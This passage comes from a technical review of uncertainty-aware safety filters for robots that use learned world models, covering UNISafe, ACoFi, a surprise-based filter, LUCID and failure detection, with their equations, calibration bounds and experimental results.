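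*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* tested the idea on a Dubins car, a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. The car is a useful test case because a numerical method can compute which of its states are truly safe. Such filters are now used beyond robot arms, since *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses one to keep a Unitree G1 humanoid away from obstacles.

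### UNISafe: uncertain transitions count as failures

A plain latent filter knows only the failures in its recordings. UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built on Dreamer, also treats any transition with high ensemble disagreement as a failure. The ensemble consists of five heads (ten for the car), trained on the encodings of a finished world model. Each head predicts a Gaussian distribution $f_k$ over the next latent state, and the uncertainty is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between these distributions:

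$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(f_k),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p(z)^2\,dz$$

The first term is the entropy of the mixture of all the heads' predictions, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. For Gaussians this has an exact formula, so the robot can compute it without random sampling.

If two heads predict 4 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, their divergence is 0.38. If both predict a standard deviation of 5 instead, the divergence falls to 0.02, although the variance of the means stays the same. The divergence is meant to be low when the heads' differences are small compared with the expected noise. But Jiménez and colleagues showed that a head's predicted noise also includes systematic errors that the head can't fit, so bad predictions can lower the divergence.

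The divergence of $K$ heads can't exceed $\log K$, or about 2.3 for ten heads. Once their predictions barely overlap, moving them further apart hardly increases the divergence.

With a threshold $\epsilon$ for the uncertainty and a positive weight $\kappa$, UNISafe replaces the margin by

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

and learns the safety value from that. The value becomes low for states that lead to uncertain transitions, so the fallback policy learns to turn away before the robot reaches them. Simply stopping the robot whenever $u$ is high would not give it this foresight.

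### What the threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction. For their experiment with the game Jenga, they held back 30 recordings. In each, they found the uncertainty that only 10% of the steps exceed. They then sorted these 30 numbers and took the 28th smallest as the threshold. For a new recording from the same source, the result guarantees that

$$P\big(\text{at least 90\% of the steps have } u\le\epsilon\big)\;\ge\;0.9$$

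This is a limit on false alarms in familiar data. It does not limit how many wrong predictions the filter misses, and even an infinitely high threshold would satisfy it. Seo and colleagues calibrated only on familiar data because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the robot has never encountered. They acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even if the transition counts as familiar.

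The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble the held-back ones. When the filter intervenes, it causes pauses and retreats that the recordings may not contain, so its real false alarm rate can be higher than guaranteed.

### The car, the blocks and the Jenga tower

In the first test on the car, the region to avoid never appeared in the training data. The table shows how well the learned value separated safe from unsafe states with each uncertainty score. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states. The last column is the share of drives that stayed safe.

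| Uncertainty score | Balanced accuracy | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Variance of the heads' means | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of RSSM transition networks | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Density of latent state and action | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Density of the latent state alone | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Latent-state density alone performs worst, consistent with the earlier point that a wrong prediction can still resemble the training data. The divergence has little advantage over plain variance here, where the car's motion is almost deterministic. The threshold matters more than the choice between those two measures, since raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered balanced accuracy to 0.71.

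In this test, "unsafe" and "unfamiliar" mean the same thing, so a good novelty detector is bound to do well. A second test separates the two by having the car avoid a circle in the middle. The recordings contain 1,000 expert drives that never fail and a varying number of random drives. With 50 random drives, the plain latent filter reached a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and UNISafe reached 0.93. With 500, both reached 0.97. Using uncertainty helped when data about failures were scarce, but made no difference once the recordings covered them.

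In a harder simulation, an arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Plain latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| UNISafe | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| UNISafe with plain variance | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| UNISafe with a density score | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

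Plain variance led to slightly fewer failures than the divergence, but it left 28% of the episodes unfinished because the filter overrode about half of all actions. The divergence was nearly as safe and interfered less with the robot's task.

When Seo and colleagues also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 49% with the plain latent filter and 22% with UNISafe. These results don't show that UNISafe's disagreement responded to the changed physics, because the blocks' size is visible and UNISafe overrode 40% of the actions.

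A policy trained in the manner of LOMPO, with the divergence as a reward penalty, failed in 63% of episodes on the original task. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced failures to 26%, though a third of the episodes then ended unfinished. Unlike a penalty, which a large enough imagined reward can outweigh, the filter forbids the action.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot with a Jenga tower. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure, then replayed the commands from 50 runs that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and 82% with the plain latent filter, a gap too large to be chance. They had even set the plain filter's threshold higher to make it more cautious. But recorded commands don't adapt after an intervention, so once a filter has moved the arm aside, the rest of the dangerous sequence may miss the tower.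 UNISafe overrode 19% of the actions and the plain filter 8%. A comparison with a filter that intervened at random 19% of the time would have shown how much of the gain comes from knocking the arm off its recorded path.

UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur. As a safeguard, Seo and colleagues propose halting the robot when even the fallback action has uncertainty above $\epsilon$. In their demonstrations, the arm kept working after the target block's colour changed and halted when the scene looked very different, but they give no error rates for this.

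Halting can't help with a hazard that is missing from the latent state. Mootz and colleagues make this point about safety filters in general, and *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* gives an example from a driving simulator. When obstacles faded from a planner's imagined rollouts, ensemble disagreement identified them with an AUROC of 0.52, barely above the chance level of 0.5.

### ACoFi: a threshold that moves

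UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) instead adjust the filter while the robot operates. They argue that UNISafe can be too cautious because it keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places that may be harmless.

Their method, ACoFi, does not change the world model or the safety value. At each step it compares the safety predicted for the last action with the safety recomputed after the next image arrives. The score $s_t$ is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic, or zero if it wasn't. ACoFi then adds a high quantile $q_t$ of the past scores to the threshold that a proposed action must pass.

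Which quantile to use depends on how often the recent bounds have failed. With $\alpha$ for the share of failures the designer accepts, adaptive conformal inference keeps a running level $\alpha_t$, takes the $(1-\alpha_t)$ quantile of the past scores, and updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the score exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. Huriot and colleagues use $\alpha=0.2$ and a step size $\lambda=0.05$. Each failure therefore lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a failure.

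If $\alpha_t$ falls to zero, the quantile becomes infinite and no further failure is possible until it rises again. A similar rule applies at the other end, so $\alpha_t$ always stays close to the range from 0 to 1. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}$$

The right side is $17/T$ for these settings. The bound requires no assumption about the data, so it still holds if the physics changes. It does not determine which steps will be failures, and they could all occur just before a collision.

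For ACoFi, a failure means that the learned safety value turned out lower than the bound, so the result doesn't cover true safety. The experiments have the same weakness, because Huriot and colleagues count a step as unsafe when the learned value is too low and don't report collisions with obstacles. In a simulated driving task with camera images, there were 287 such steps per thousand without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on $\alpha$. The car reached about one goal per run with either filter, compared with about six without a filter.

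### Where the car moves faster than predicted

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested both methods on a Dubins car with a slippery region around an obstacle. Inside the region, the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The car also crashed with ACoFi, whose score remained at zero for several steps after the car entered the region because the recomputed safety was no lower than the predicted one.

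The flat disagreement is consistent with the slippery-floor result on Push-T. Cao and Bansal also map disagreement over positions and headings, and find no difference between the inside and outside of the region. The map is weaker evidence than the crash because position and heading don't include the car's speed, so the heads may have lacked the information to distinguish the two areas. During the drive, the model's memory had received several frames of a car moving too fast, and disagreement still didn't rise.

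ACoFi's failure has a different cause. Its score uses the new image, but only through the learned safety value, which comes from rollouts in which the car never speeds up. Predicted and recomputed safety can therefore match and both be wrong, much as Dreamer's critic becomes consistent with its model. Huriot and colleagues had tested random speed changes that averaged out to the training speed, whereas this car is always too fast.

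Cao and Bansal therefore measure surprise directly, as the distance $e_t=\|z_t-\hat z_t\|$ between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. They feed these distances into the same adaptive update to get a radius $q_{t+1}$, and judge the next action by the worst value near its predicted outcome:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_z V(z)\quad\text{such that}\quad \|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le\min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})$$

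Suppose the value at the predicted state is 0.5 and drops by 0.2 for each unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter requires a value of at least 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the worst value is 0.4, so the filter allows the action. If higher surprise increases the radius to 2, the worst value is 0.1, so the fallback policy takes over. In the experiment, surprise rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery region, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

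The cap $q_{\max}$ keeps the search from wandering into latent states that mean nothing. It comes from held-back recordings, by the same two-stage procedure as UNISafe's threshold, with $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ for the share of steps allowed above it and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ for the share of recordings that may break this rule. A step can fall outside the radius because the adaptive radius was too small or because the cap was. Adding the two rates gives their theorem:

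$$P\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[e_t>\min(q_t,q_{\max})\big]\;\le\;\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda}{\lambda T}\right)\ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$$

In the experiments on a real arm, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and both $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem guarantees with a probability of 75% that surprise exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of the steps. This bound is very loose, and it assumes that the new run resembles the calibration recordings. It therefore no longer holds if the floor becomes slippery, whereas the bound for the adaptive radius without a cap still does.

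### A vase, a tomato and 480 runs

The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In simulation, a robot arm has to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the other methods. Cao and Bansal then created mismatches by changing the length of each time step, or by giving the world model images that were two or four steps old. Their filter had the highest success rate under these mismatches, and far fewer failures than the plain latent filter and ACoFi.

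UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these mismatches, but it often stalled. Its disagreement repeatedly crossed the threshold, the fallback policy took over each time, and the arm ended up in unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover. Disagreement was too high in this task, unlike in the car task, where it was too low. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm task's richer images and contacts make disagreement more likely. UNISafe's interventions may also have moved the arm into states not covered by the data used to calibrate the threshold.

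Their own filter also left more episodes unfinished when conditions changed. They explain that the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption and point out that a toppled vase is worse than an incomplete job.

The real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many of the recorded failures. When the recorded motion jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe both did well, UNISafe because the jerk was an unfamiliar action that made its heads' predictions diverge.

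In the third condition, the world model received images delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second. The best of the three other methods rescued half as many runs as Cao and Bansal's filter. In the example they show, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold because the delayed images were still familiar input, so the heads' predictions agreed. Surprise was high throughout because the arm's commands no longer matched what the images showed.

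UNISafe didn't stall in these runs, but the runs replayed recorded commands, which continue whatever the filter does, so they were unlikely to reveal stalling. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step to search for the worst latent state, twice as long as the other filters but still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

### What surprise leaves open

Surprise can be measured only after the robot has acted. The car drove on the slippery region for several steps before it reached the obstacle, so the filter had time to widen its radius. If the region had begun right at the obstacle, surprise would not have become large until the car crashed. Disagreement can provide a warning before the first step, as it did in the jerked-tomato runs.

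The encoder's errors, such as constant misreadings and errors caused by glare, also affect surprise. In Dreamer, surprise can be smaller than the real mismatch, because training pulls the encoder's latent state towards the prediction.

Even a perfect measurement of latent error doesn't show that the robot is safe, because the filter searches for the worst value of $V$, and $V$ comes from the same faulty rollouts. If $V$ is too high everywhere within the cap, the filter won't intervene, however high the surprise. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and offers no formal guarantee of safety.

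### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) deals with variation that the robot can't observe but that is present in its training data, such as the amount of oil on a spatula. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so the members of an ensemble should learn to agree about it. A plain latent filter averages over the possible outcomes and may accept an action that goes badly one time in three.

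Their method, LUCID, trains an opponent that shifts the world model's predictions towards failure, while the fallback policy learns to stay safe regardless. With $f$ for the predicted distribution over the next latent state and $f^d$ for the shifted one,

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\min_{f^d}\,\mathbb E_{z'\sim f^d}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f^d\,\|\,f)\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

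Seo and Bajcsy use held-out recordings to set the limit $\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$ so that the divergence between posterior and prior stays within it throughout nearly all of them. In effect, they measure surprise in advance and allow the opponent as much as ordinary operation produces, so the filter doesn't have to wait for something to go wrong. A density model also stops the opponent from choosing latent states unlike any in the training data.

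LUCID's balanced accuracy was 0.96 on a Dubins car whose position drifts at random. Without the density limit it fell to 0.62, because the opponent could choose absurd accidents and the filter classified most safe states as unsafe. Limiting the opponent by plain distance in latent space instead of the divergence gave a balanced accuracy of 0.88, and only 0.61 on a second car whose steering sometimes reverses. Cao and Bansal's filter also searches within a plain distance, so these results suggest that a better measure of distance could improve it too, although the comparison isn't exact because their radius adapts during the run.

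In a simulated pouring task, an arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness vary from run to run. With a Dreamer agent proposing the actions, the results over 2,000 runs were:

| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Plain latent filter | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Worst of several sampled outcomes | 0.46 | 0.50 |
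| LUCID without the density limit | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| LUCID | 0.73 | 0.19 |

Sampling helps little because a few samples rarely include the bad outcome in a latent space with about a thousand dimensions. LUCID also helped when the physics was fixed, with a failure rate of 18%, compared with 39% for the plain filter. Differences in the blocks' positions that were too small for the camera to detect still made the outcome uncertain.

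In another test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful recordings of a human operator under 20 different physics settings. With LUCID, 77 of the recordings avoided failure in every setting, compared with 11 with the plain latent filter. But LUCID barely changed the share of replays that completed the task, which was 34%, compared with 33% with no filter. It mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts, and a filter can do little more than that when the commands don't adapt.

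In a test on hardware, a robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without flipping it, with three different surfaces on the spatula. LUCID cut failures from 44% to 13%. Seo and Bajcsy also used LUCID to choose among eight action sequences proposed by a large pretrained robot policy, which raised the number of successes from 7 to 14 in 20 trials. Choosing by the model's ordinary predictions brought no improvement.

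Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that LUCID can't prepare for outcomes that the world model has never learned to represent. It would give a robot trained only on dry floors no protection on a wet one. LUCID also needs a model that predicts a distribution, which rules out DINO-WM in its usual form.

### Detecting failures without correcting them

A simpler use of uncertainty is to raise an alarm and leave the response to a person. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, took this approach with a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their world model uses a frozen video encoder from NVIDIA and was trained only on runs without failures. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every part of the next latent state without using an ensemble, and the average standard deviation is the alarm signal.

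The test set contained seven normal runs and nine failures, mostly dropped cables. Averaged over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs, the predicted spread classified 92.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 89.3% for a density model, 87.9% for surprise and 61.0% for the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Each of the 16 runs accounts for about six percentage points, so there are too few to rank the first three methods reliably, though their lead over reconstruction error is more convincing.

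The signal often rose before the cable fell. It also rose during harmless grasping attempts, which Ward and colleagues attribute to the small share of such attempts in the training data. Khan and Šiljak found the same mixture of rarity and difficulty in ensemble disagreement.

On Push-T, however, Ward and colleagues report that their signal was generally higher when they halved or removed the block's friction, while the disagreement that Khan and Šiljak measured fell on a slippery floor. The two experiments differ in more than the signal. Khan and Šiljak kept the actions fixed, whereas Ward and colleagues let a policy react to the altered block and scored each run by the signal's highest smoothed value. A policy that struggles with a sliding block soon gets into positions that never occur in successful runs, and those positions could raise the predicted spread even if the model can't detect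 the change in friction itself. Running both signals on the same rollouts would settle whether the signals or the experimental setups explain the opposite results.
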